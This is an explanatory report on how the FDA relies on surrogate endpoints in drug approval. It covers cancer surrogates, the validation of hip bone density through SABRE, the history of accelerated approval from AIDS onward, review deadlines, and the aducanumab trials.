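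These figures probably make the surrogates look somewhat worse than they are. As in the breast cancer analysis above, random error lowers the correlations, and later treatment can hide a survival difference. Thirteen of the 15 analyses also used only trials that companies had submitted to the FDA. Walia and colleagues object that such trials often have the most favourable results. Leaving out unsuccessful trials could bias the correlation in either direction, because it narrows the range of effects, which tends to weaken a correlation.

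Other studies are not much more encouraging. Walia and colleagues cite a systematic review by Haslam, Hey and colleagues (2019), in which only 11 per cent of 78 trial-level studies reported a high correlation between the surrogate and survival. In *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* (2020), Chen, Haslam and Prasad counted about 194 uses of surrogates in cancer drug approvals since 1992. In about a third of these, the FDA was using the surrogate for the first time in that type of cancer, often with weak evidence or none. Haslam and Prasad co-wrote all three papers and are critical of how the FDA uses surrogates, but the correlations in the table above are the agency's own.

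### The same surrogate in different diseases

The FDA lists progression-free survival for colorectal cancer and breast cancer in a single entry, but the evidence for the two is quite different. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants faster clinical trials, describes progression-free survival as highly predictive of overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer but as having little validity in breast cancer.

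For colorectal cancer, this description fits the older chemotherapy trials (R² of about 0.98) better than the later, larger set of trials (R² of 0.46). In metastatic breast cancer, the FDA analysed 13 trials using the clinical benefit rate, roughly the share of patients whose tumours shrink or stay stable for some months. A treatment's effect on this rate correlated with its effect on progression-free survival (r = 0.72) but barely with its effect on overall survival (r = 0.10). A likely reason for the difference between the cancers is that many women with metastatic breast cancer live for a long time after their first progression and receive several more treatments, while patients in the older colorectal trials had few options left.

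The lung cancer results suggest that a surrogate's reliability also depends on the type of drug. Progression-free survival predicted overall survival fairly well in trials of immunotherapy and hardly at all in trials of mostly targeted drugs. In some of the targeted drug trials, patients in the control group could take the new drug once their cancer had progressed, which would have reduced any difference in overall survival.

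### Surrogates for chronic diseases

Outside cancer, the main problem is a lack of published analyses. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 systematic review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases. For 22 surrogates, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis that related a treatment's effect on the surrogate to its effect on patients. Only three of the other 15 had a consistently strong association between the two effects.

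The lack of a meta-analysis is not evidence that a surrogate is bad. Some of the 22 may be as reliable as blood potassium is in patients with too much potassium. But neither an outsider nor a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug can easily tell which ones.

### Bone density and the fluoride trial

The most thorough recent test of a surrogate concerns osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Since the 1980s, doctors have diagnosed it by measuring bone mineral density with a low-dose X-ray scan. Because women with dense bones have far fewer fractures, density seemed a natural endpoint for drug trials, and companies used it as one until researchers tested fluoride.

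In a four-year trial, Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues gave 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis calcium and either sodium fluoride or a placebo (*Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*). Compared with placebo, fluoride raised bone density by 35 per cent in the lower spine and 12 per cent in the neck of the thigh bone. But they reported that it didn't reduce spinal fractures and that it increased fractures elsewhere. Only about two thirds of the women completed the trial. In a later trial of 85 older women, those given a slow-release form had fewer spinal fractures, so the result may depend on the dose or the preparation.

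In response, the FDA stopped relying on density. According to *Bone Strength and Surrogate Markers* (Miller, 2012), it required evidence that every later drug for postmenopausal osteoporosis reduced fractures.

Many bone researchers now regard fluoride as an exception because they understand what went wrong. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride replaces hydroxyl groups in the crystals of bone mineral, which makes the bone denser but more brittle. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that maintain bone, slowing its breakdown or stimulating new growth, and they preserve or improve its structure. The think tank also argues that a drug like fluoride would not reach human trials today, because companies must first show in animals that denser bone is also stronger.

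This seems right for drugs that work like existing ones. It's less reassuring for a drug with a completely new mechanism, because researchers worked out why fluoride was an exception only after the trial had failed.

### What fracture trials cost

Fractures are uncommon even among women with osteoporosis, so a trial that counts them has to be very large. Existing drugs reduce fractures outside the spine by 20 to 25 per cent. A trial would need between about 510 and 840 such fractures to detect an effect of that size reliably, by the formula given earlier. Giving a placebo to women at high risk is also hard to justify when effective drugs exist, so companies enrol women at lower risk. These women have fewer fractures, so the trials have to be even larger.

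In a trial that measures bone density, every woman scanned at the start and the end provides data. The table compares the two kinds of trial, using the Institute for Progress's estimates for everything except the length of the density trial.

| | Trial measuring fractures | Trial measuring bone density |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10,000 to 16,000 | 500 to 1,000 |
| Length | 3 to 5 years, often longer | 2 years per patient |
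| Cost | $500 million or more | Under $100 million |

The think tank expected density trials to take less than 18 months, but the measure the FDA eventually accepted is the change in density after 24 months.

### SABRE

In 2013 academics led by Dennis Black, Mary Bouxsein and Richard Eastell began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE). They wanted to know whether a drug's effect on bone density predicts its effect on fractures. They could use data from existing trials, because companies had measured bone density in practically every osteoporosis trial for decades.

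Collecting the data took most of the first five years. The trials belonged to many companies, and some data sets had changed owners through mergers and licensing deals, so the team had to trace each one and negotiate legal terms for it. The FNIH's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* (2016), submitted to the FDA by the foundation that hosted the project, lists 55 trials of 14 drugs with 155,189 patients. The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) gives the final total as 52 trials and 160,000 patients, from about 15 companies.

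*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) uses the trial-level method described in the previous section, with hip bone density as the surrogate and fractures as the outcome. It reports an R² of 0.73 for spinal fractures and 0.71 for all fractures that caused symptoms, both above 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. The confidence intervals are wide, running from about 0.3 to above 0.8, because each figure comes from only 14 or 15 trials. On the German scale that Walia and colleagues applied to cancer, the correlation would only just count as high for spinal fractures and would count as medium for all fractures that caused symptoms.

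The surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement that predicts some real benefit, was a difference in bone density of 1.4 percentage points for spinal fractures and 2.0 for all symptomatic fractures. In its submission to the FDA, the SABRE team suggested a much stricter standard, with the chance of a real reduction in fractures "perhaps as high as 99.9%". The team thought this would require a difference of more than 4 to 5 points.

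Because of fluoride, the researchers also checked whether the relationship held for drugs that work in different ways. Most of the trials tested drugs that slow bone breakdown. Only two trials of other drugs had measured density at 24 months, and both fit the relationship. Using density at 12 months allowed the researchers to include five such trials, but the correlation was weaker. Romosozumab, which raised density by about 6 per cent in a year, was within the range the model predicted. These results are encouraging, but there were too few trials to analyse the newer kinds of drug separately.

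In another check, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) simulated small trials from the real data to test whether decisions based on bone density would match those based on fractures (*Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*). According to Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, the two generally agreed in simulated trials of about 500 people.

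### The FDA's decision

SABRE applied through the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program, which the Cures Act gave a basis in law. Applicants submit a letter of intent, then an analysis plan, then the full evidence. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker for a defined use, any company can use it that way without negotiating again.

The SABRE project took 12 years to get its surrogate qualified. It sent its first letter of intent in 2016, and the FDA accepted its plan in 2022. In March 2024 the agency promised a ruling within ten months (ASBMR, 2024), but it ruled almost a year late. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified the percentage change in total hip density at 24 months as a validated surrogate for phase 3 trials in postmenopausal women with osteoporosis at risk of fracture. It was the first surrogate endpoint qualified through the programme.

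The decision went further than SABRE had originally asked. Under its early proposal, a new drug would still have had to reduce spinal fractures in a randomised trial, and accelerated approval would have been followed by a study to confirm the benefit. Kawaguchi points out that the evidence behind the qualification concerns average differences between groups, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether a particular patient whose bone density has risen will avoid a fracture. He also thinks that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence.

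Using bone density instead of fractures as the endpoint allows smaller trials, which are more likely to miss side effects. Merck tested odanacatib in more than 16,000 women, and the drug reduced fractures about as much as its effect on density would predict. The company abandoned it because an analysis of the trial found a higher risk of stroke. If Merck had been able to use density as the endpoint, it might have tested the drug in a thousand women or fewer, and would probably have missed this risk. SABRE acknowledges the danger in its submission and suggests larger and longer safety studies, perhaps after approval.

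### Why so few surrogates get this treatment

SABRE spent about $2 million over 12 years, less than half of one per cent of the cost of a single fracture trial. Most of the money came from companies, and some came from small grants, including one from the National Dairy Council. SABRE's leaders did the work alongside their teaching and research, and one of them told the Institute for Progress that the project would have gone faster with more staff to handle the data.

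The think tank argues that nobody paid more for this valuable work because a validated surrogate is a public good. Any company can use it, including those that contributed nothing, and nobody can patent it. The benefit may also come too late for the companies that paid, because qualification can take longer than a company's drug programme. Universities reward researchers more for discovering new biomarkers than for checking old ones, and government agencies provided only a small part of SABRE's budget.

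The other candidates in the programme fit this explanation. When the Institute for Progress looked, there were only four besides bone density. Two, both measures of liver stiffness, had private sponsors, and each sponsor owned the technology used to take the measurement.

Scattered data make the work more expensive. Several online archives now hold patient data from clinical trials, but researchers often have to apply separately for each study, and the systems don't work together. SABRE has not solved this problem for other researchers. Vilaca and colleagues explain that their agreements with the companies allow the data to be used only for work on surrogate markers and forbid the university that holds the data from sharing it.

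The FDA weakens the incentive further by agreeing on surrogates privately with individual companies. In July 2025, five months before it qualified bone density, it allowed Entera Bio to use density as the endpoint in its phase 3 trial. This was good for Entera, and probably for patients, but it shows that a company can sometimes get the endpoint it needs without paying for validation. Companies whose drugs are already on sale have even less reason to study the surrogates behind their approvals because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, a study might show that the surrogate doesn't predict any benefit.

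### Would better validation make more surrogates usable?

Critics of weak surrogates and advocates of faster approval agree on much of this. The Federation of American Scientists wants public agencies to fund meta-analyses, and wants the FDA to review its listed surrogates every year and retire those that fail. The Institute for Progress complains that new surrogates have to go through years of review, while old ones stay in use because the FDA has accepted them before.

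The case for spending more on validating surrogates is strong where the trials already exist, as they did for bone density. A validated surrogate can make research cheaper across a whole field, which encourages companies to invest. The Institute for Progress cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which estimated that shortening the time to market by one year raises investment in research and development by 7 to 23 per cent. But a company gains that year whether or not the surrogate is valid, so the same incentive draws money towards bad surrogates if the FDA accepts them.

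In cancer, many of the FDA's analyses suggest that more testing would remove some surrogates from the list or restrict them to particular drugs. For a newly discovered biomarker, there may be no trials to analyse, and the Institute for Progress thinks validating one could take decades.

SABRE could validate bone density only because companies had spent decades running the large fracture trials that density measurements will now replace. If companies stop running those trials, researchers will have little new evidence on whether the relationship between density and fractures still holds for the next generation of drugs. In colorectal cancer, the relationship between the surrogate and survival weakened as treatments changed, and analysts could detect this because the newer trials still recorded deaths.

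## How did the FDA come to rely on surrogates, and how much was due to pressure?

### The 1962 law and the "drug lag"

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without showing that it worked. Federal law had required accurate labels since 1906 and evidence of safety since 1938. Congress added a requirement for evidence of effectiveness in the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in other countries, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. According to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026), companies then had to run "adequate and well-controlled" trials, which people typically took to mean at least two randomised trials.

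A second trial is meant to guard against chance results. With the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial, and about a one in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. But a second trial doesn't protect patients against a bad surrogate, since more trials of encainide and flecainide would only have confirmed that the drugs suppressed premature heartbeats.

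The law did not specify what kind of effect a drug should have. A company had to show the effect it claimed, so it could win approval for a blood pressure drug by showing that the drug lowered blood pressure, without having to measure its effect on strokes. The FDA therefore needed no new powers to approve drugs based on surrogates, and it was doing so long before the AIDS epidemic.

In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many new drugs reached patients in Britain years earlier than in the United States, and the term "drug lag" caught on. According to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), critics from the 1970s to the 1990s objected more to how long the FDA took to approve drugs than to which drugs it rejected.

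The FDA can approve drugs sooner by reviewing applications faster, which saves months, or by accepting shorter trials, which can save years. Surrogates shorten trials, but some of the best evidence on outside pressure concerns only the speed of review.

### AIDS activists and the 1992 rule

The FDA approved the first AIDS drug, zidovudine (AZT), in March 1987 based on deaths rather than a surrogate. When investigators stopped the main trial, 19 patients on placebo had died, compared with one on the drug. But those patients were already very ill, and counting deaths among people at an earlier stage of infection would have taken much longer.

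AIDS activists argued that the FDA's process was too slow for a fatal disease. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* describes how they pushed the agency to formalise its loose arrangements for supplying experimental drugs. In 1987 the FDA began allowing patients to get such drugs outside trials, and in 1988 it introduced a faster route to approval for some drugs for conditions such as AIDS. A "parallel track" proposed in 1990 would supply unapproved drugs to people who could not join a trial.

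ACT UP, the best-known activist group, confronted officials at the FDA and the National Institutes of Health. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context* credits these confrontations with speeding up approval by at least two years and winning patients a place on the agencies' decision-making bodies. Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, came to agree with much of the criticism. In the interview *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*, he recalls that patients could get a new drug only by joining a trial, and that the FDA then took several years to approve it. He thinks this rigid approach had worked well for other diseases but did not suit HIV, and that the activists knew it.

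There is good evidence that patients changed the rules, though the figure of two years is a historical judgement, not a measurement. Demonstrators protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988, and the agency published its faster route later that month. But the activists had an ally in a White House task force on deregulation, which had already asked for something similar.

Patients disagreed about how quickly the FDA should approve drugs. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, urged the FDA to ask for a large trial before approving saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug. The group worried that patients would otherwise never find out whether the drug helped.

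Didanosine was the first important approval based on an HIV surrogate. *Tribute to John C. Martin at the Twentieth Anniversary of the Breakthrough* gives the approval date as 9 October 1991. The FDA relied largely on the drug's effect on CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV destroys. People with low CD4 counts get the infections that define AIDS, so a drug that raised the count seemed likely to help. A randomised trial published the following year supported the decision. Patients who switched from zidovudine to didanosine had fewer new AIDS-defining illnesses and deaths than those who stayed on zidovudine, although the trial did not show that they lived longer.

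In December 1992 the FDA turned this approach into a general rule, accelerated approval. The rule covered any serious or life-threatening disease, so drugs unrelated to AIDS were eligible from the start.

### CD4 counts, Concorde and viral load

Within months, a large trial cast doubt on CD4 counts. Concorde, which ran in Britain, Ireland and France, enrolled 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Half started zidovudine immediately, and the rest waited until they became ill or, after the protocol changed, until their CD4 counts fell.

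After three months, immediate treatment had raised CD4 counts by about 30 cells per microlitre of blood relative to deferred treatment, and the difference persisted. But after three years, 18 per cent of patients in each group had developed AIDS or died. Survival was 92 per cent with immediate treatment and 94 per cent with deferred treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators published preliminary results in 1993 and full results in 1994, and warned against the uncritical use of CD4 counts as a surrogate.

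Concorde showed that a modest rise in CD4 count was not enough to establish a lasting benefit. The counts still predicted which patients would fall ill, and zidovudine had clearly saved lives among sicker patients over a short period. Viral resistance is the likely reason the benefit did not last. *Past HIV-1 Medications and the Current Status of Combined Antiretroviral Therapy Options* explains that zidovudine, didanosine and the other early drugs all blocked the same step in the virus's life cycle, and none of them controlled the virus for long.

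In the mid-1990s, researchers began to combine these drugs with protease inhibitors, which attack a different step. New tests could also measure viral load, the amount of HIV genetic material in the blood. Viral load was a better surrogate than the CD4 count because it measured the cause of the disease rather than some of the damage, and because the new combinations had a far larger effect on it, often making the virus undetectable.

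Trials that counted illnesses and deaths confirmed that drug combinations including a protease inhibitor helped patients with HIV. In one American trial of 1,156 patients, published in 1997, 6 per cent of those taking three drugs including a protease inhibitor developed AIDS or died, compared with 11 per cent of those taking two older drugs. FDA scientists and others then pooled data from several trials and found that larger and more durable falls in viral load were associated with a lower risk of illness. The agency came to accept viral suppression at 24 weeks as evidence for accelerated approval and at 48 weeks for regular approval.

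HIV is often and fairly cited as the great success of accelerated approval. But the FDA started with a different surrogate from the one that succeeded, and it could tell which one worked only because investigators were still running trials that measured illness and death.

### What Congress changed

The FDA started accelerated approval itself, through its 1992 rule. Congress put the pathway into law in 1997 and broadened the wording in 2012, when it told the agency to consider how severe and rare a disease is and what other treatments exist.

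Congress had more influence on the number of trials. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* explains that the 1997 law allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one adequate and well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence. The agency had sometimes accepted one trial before, but now it had explicit permission. The Cures Act of 2016, which also required the list of surrogates, encouraged the agency to use this flexibility and to accept more evidence from sources such as medical records. In 2022, however, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers over confirmatory trials.

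It's hard to tell how much difference each law made. According to Narayan and colleagues, the share of approvals with two pivotal trials, the main trials testing whether a drug works, fell from about 81 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 53 per cent in 2015 to 2017. Most of that period was before the Cures Act. The 1997 law could explain the fall, but companies were also moving into cancer and rare diseases, where second trials are harder to run. Narayan and colleagues say their study can't attribute the later decline to the Cures Act or any other single policy.

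### Patent time and company investment

Drug companies have a financial reason to want surrogates. An American patent lasts 20 years, and they usually file for one soon after discovering a compound, so each year spent on trials leaves one less year of protected sales.

Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, illustrate this with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread, and took three years. The other tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate, and took 18 years because most of the men lived for a long time. If each sponsor had obtained a patent on the day its trial began and received no extension, the first would have had 17 years of protected sales and the second two. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

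The same pattern appears across cancer research. Between 1973 and 2011, investigators ran nearly 12,000 trials open to patients with metastatic cancer, about 10 per cent of whom survive for five years, and just over 6,000 for patients with localised cancer, about 70 per cent of whom survive that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

Budish and colleagues tested whether advanced cancer attracted more research simply because scientists had more ideas for treating it. They looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts surrogates, where trials can be short even if patients survive for a long time. In those cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research. They also found that longer survival discouraged privately funded research more than publicly funded research, which suggests that companies' incentives are part of the cause. The Institute for Progress cites their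 comparison of blood cancers with solid tumours. The FDA used surrogates in 92 per cent of approvals for blood cancers and 53 per cent for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment.

Budish and colleagues can't tell whether patents matter more than investors' general impatience. Their evidence shows how companies respond once the FDA has accepted a surrogate, not that companies persuaded the agency to accept one. That response could still increase the number and share of approvals based on surrogates, even if the agency's standards stayed the same, because companies will choose to develop drugs for the diseases where a short trial is enough.

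Small companies have another reason to like accelerated approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that it lets a biotechnology firm with little money start earning revenue before paying for a full set of trials. They think the pathway now solves an economic problem as well as the timing problem the FDA designed it for.

A company's finances came up in at least one FDA decision. In 2016 the agency granted accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by the small company Sarepta, because it slightly increased dystrophin. Families had campaigned hard for the drug. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, overruled her own reviewers. FDA documents record her warning that without approval Sarepta would lack the money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. She also gave scientific reasons, so we can't know whether she would have decided differently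 about a richer company. But the documents are much more direct evidence of pressure on a decision than a correlation between laws and approvals.

### Review deadlines and user fees

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the FDA, Congress and outside groups. Companies would pay fees so the agency could hire more staff, and the agency would aim to finish 90% of reviews by a deadline. By 2008, the fees covered about half of the $680 million cost of reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

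Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the approval rate among drugs still waiting. Priority drugs, which treat conditions with no good alternative or offer a significant improvement, had a six-month deadline. Once the deadline was in force, the approval rate in the sixth month was eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to a twelfth of its sixth-month level. The approval rate had no such peak before 1992.

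Other drugs at first had a deadline of 12 months, and their approvals peaked in the twelfth month. After the 1997 law, the deadline became 10 months and the peak moved to the tenth. It's hard to think of an explanation other than the deadline.

The evidence that deadlines led to worse decisions is weaker but still worrying. Among drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about seven times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and about three times the odds of a new "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In an earlier version of the research, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved just before a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the other 216. At the lower rate, about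 three of the 97 would have had such problems, rather than about 14.

Reviewers may have rushed. Or drugs with worrying side effects may take longer to review, making them more likely to be undecided as the deadline approaches. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address the second possibility by comparing the drugs with those approved at a similar stage of review before 1992, and got similar results. The FDA disputed the earlier research, but Carpenter's revised analysis still found the link. He accepted that nobody could identify a particular drug for which two more months would have made the difference.

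This evidence does not show that deadlines made the FDA approve drugs it would otherwise have rejected, because Carpenter and colleagues studied only approved drugs. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, and the company pays its application fee either way. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs late in a review, when officials have too little time to settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage the drug's risks.

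A hurried reviewer might look less carefully at a surrogate, but Carpenter and colleagues did not compare drugs approved on surrogates with other drugs. User fees are thus a well-documented influence on when the FDA decides and a plausible influence on drug safety, but whether they explain the use of surrogates is untested.

### From HIV to cancer and rare diseases

Accelerated approval began with HIV and other infections, and companies now use it mostly for other diseases. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate Endpoints in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that only 24.3 per cent of accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2024 were for diseases other than cancer. Of 50 non-cancer drugs in a breakdown by RAPS, 30 had a rare disease designation and only five were for infectious diseases. Together these figures imply that infections accounted for about one accelerated approval in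 forty.

The use of accelerated approval has also grown, especially since the late 2010s. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* puts the total number of accelerated approvals at more than 300. Still, only nine of the 55 new drugs the FDA approved in 2023 used this pathway. Counting accelerated approvals understates the agency's reliance on surrogates, because many regular approvals also rest on them.

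Cancer is the clearest example. In a July 2026 *JAMA* study, summarised by RAPS, Brian Shkabari and colleagues examined 385 approvals of drugs for adult cancers between 2006 and 2025. Sixty per cent were for new uses of existing drugs, and only a little over a quarter were accelerated. The table shows how the evidence changed.

| Share of adult cancer approvals | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
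| Main endpoint was overall survival | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Main endpoint was progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Main endpoint was response rate | 10% | 42.6% |
| Based on a single-arm trial | 12.9% | 37.2% |
| Based on a phase 3 trial | 83.9% | 64.8% |
| Chemotherapy drugs | 40.0% | 3.9% |

The percentages for the first period seem to come from only about 30 approvals (12.9 per cent is four out of 31), so they are imprecise. Even so, the rise in the use of response rate is too large to be due to chance.

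Some of the change is probably due to better drugs. Companies have largely switched from developing chemotherapy to developing targeted drugs and immunotherapies. A targeted drug may shrink most tumours that carry a particular mutation, which can be convincing without a control group, and there may be too few patients with that mutation for a large trial. But response rate is further removed from survival than progression-free survival is, and Shkabari and colleagues note that it correlates less well with survival.

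Shkabari and colleagues mainly argue that the FDA uses accelerated approval too little for cancer drugs, because regular approval requires no confirmatory trial. This is the opposite of the usual criticism. Most of the approvals they examined were for new uses, most were regular, and most relied on surrogates, though fewer than half may have had all three features.

The FDA's own figures for one recent year support this. Of 17 completely new cancer drugs, eight received accelerated approval and nine regular approval. Of 38 new uses for existing cancer drugs, only one received accelerated approval.

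### Fewer studies for each drug

Narayan and colleagues report that, across all types of new drug, the mean number of studies behind each approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. The share of new drugs with three or more trials behind them fell from 59.1 per cent to 5.6 per cent over the same period, and 69.4 per cent had only one in 2024.

The direction of this trend is believable, but the yearly means need some caution. For 2023, Narayan and colleagues give a mean of 2.49 studies, or 1.85 without a single diabetes drug that had nine. In an average over the 55 drugs approved that year, removing that drug would change the mean by at most about 0.13, so the means may give extra weight to drugs with many registered studies. Their statistical test for the trend also appears to treat each of about 6,750 studies as a separate observation, although there were only a few hundred drugs, which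 would make the result look more certain than it is. The percentages of drugs with one trial or with three or more seem more reliable. For example, 59.1 per cent matches 13 of the 22 new drugs the FDA approved in 2016.

They also found that industry's share of the studies linked to each year's drugs rose from 44.6 to 80.4 per cent. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because university researchers often study a drug after it comes on sale. They had years to register studies of the 2016 drugs but hardly any time for the 2024 drugs.

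The number of trials is a crude measure of evidence. One large trial that counts deaths is more informative than three small ones that measure a doubtful surrogate. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* compared 273 drugs approved in three periods between 1995 and 2017. The later approvals rested on fewer pivotal trials with less rigorous designs, but those trials lasted longer, which made them better able to catch delayed side effects and show whether a benefit persists.

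### Eroded standards or a deliberate choice?

Many critics see this as an erosion of standards. Others think society decided to accept more uncertainty so that gravely ill people could have drugs sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues consulted companies, insurers, patient groups and experts, who largely accept that some drugs with accelerated approval will turn out not to work.

The rival view is mostly right about accelerated approval. The pathway uses a different standard from the one Congress set in 1962, but the FDA adopted it openly after patients had asked for faster access, and Congress later endorsed it twice. It is limited to serious conditions, and companies must test after approval whether the drug benefits patients. People who are likely to die within a year or two may reasonably prefer an uncertain drug now to a proven one that arrives too late.

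This defence is weaker for regular approvals of cancer drugs based on response rate. The patients are just as ill, but nobody is required to find out later whether the drug helped them. A defender could reply that most of these approvals are for new uses of drugs that doctors already know well, and that the FDA reserves regular approval for larger and more lasting responses. Both points reduce the risk, but a drug that extends survival in one cancer may not do so in another. Bevacizumab extended survival in colorectal cancer but not in breast cancer. If the public accepted uncertainty on the condition that companies would resolve it, regular approval based on a weak surrogate doesn't meet that condition.

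The falling number of trials is harder to explain. Narayan and colleagues did not separate drugs for fatal diseases from drugs for milder ones, so their figures could reflect a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, a lower standard for all drugs, or some of each. They also say their study does not establish that patients are at greater risk.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, then one of his senior deputies, announced that the agency would generally require only one pivotal trial for a new drug, a change clearly not confined to drugs for the gravely ill. Prasad is also a co-author of the critical reviews of cancer surrogates described above. BioPharma Dive reports that the two men argued that modern methods allow companies and the agency to concentrate on a single high-quality trial, and notes that many drugs had already reached the market with one.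 *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval* (Beaney, 2026) reports that both men deny they are relaxing standards.

The 1997 law gives the officials the authority to do this, but Congress only permitted single trials and did not make them the default for every kind of drug. The officials announced the policy in a medical journal. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports concerns from former FDA leaders about how the agency developed and announced it. Relying on one trial mainly increases the risk of being misled by chance, and when a drug is tested on a surrogate rather than on survival, patients also face the risk that the surrogate is wrong.

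## What happened with aducanumab?

Aducanumab is an antibody that the American company Biogen developed to clear amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials that measured patients' memory and daily functioning directly. One trial found a small benefit and the other found none. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it removed plaque, even though the agency already had the clinical results.

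### The amyloid hypothesis

Beta-amyloid is a protein fragment that clumps into plaques between brain cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up starts Alzheimer's disease by triggering changes in a second protein, tau, which forms tangles inside the cells, and the cells then die. Much of the evidence is genetic. People in some families inherit mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid, and they accumulate more of it and develop Alzheimer's.

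Amyloid could cause Alzheimer's disease and still be a poor surrogate. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*, written largely by Biogen employees, explains that plaque builds up over decades and levels off years before symptoms appear. Tau tangles track patients' decline more closely than plaque does. If amyloid only starts the disease, removing it from someone who is already ill may come too late. The first antibodies against amyloid failed in trials, but they removed so little plaque that the trials were a weak test of whether removing it helps patients.

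Doctors measure plaque with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a radioactive tracer that binds to plaque, scan the brain, and divide the signal from the affected parts by the signal from a reference region. Researchers often convert this ratio, the standardized uptake value ratio (SUVR), to centiloids, a scale on which 0 is the average for people without amyloid and 100 is the average for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. The scans agree well with autopsies, but the tracers can't detect the smaller, soluble clumps of amyloid that may also damage cells.

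### EMERGE and ENGAGE

Biogen began two almost identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, in 2015. They enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's and randomly assigned them to infusions of a placebo or of a low or high dose of aducanumab every four weeks. Carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, initially got lower doses because they are more prone to brain swelling on drugs like aducanumab. At first the high dose was 6 mg per kilogram of body weight for carriers and 10 mg for everyone else.

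The main outcome was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* describes how a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas, including memory, judgement and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The ratings add up to a total between 0 and 18.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after a planned interim analysis of their pooled data predicted that the drug would fail. About six months later, with more data, the company announced that the prediction was wrong and that the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE. The table gives the results for the high dose after 78 weeks. The patient numbers come from *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, the CDR-SB results from *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's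 Disease*, and the plaque measurements from *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026).

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised, all groups | 1,643 | 1,653 |
| Patients who completed the trial | 874 | 938 |
| Plaque removed, compared with placebo | 64 centiloids | 54 centiloids |
| Difference in CDR-SB, compared with placebo | −0.39 | +0.03 |
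| 95 per cent confidence interval | −0.69 to −0.09 | −0.26 to 0.33 |
| p-value | 0.012 | 0.833 |

In EMERGE, patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and those on the high dose by 1.35, which is 22 per cent less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo. The low dose had no significant benefit in either trial.

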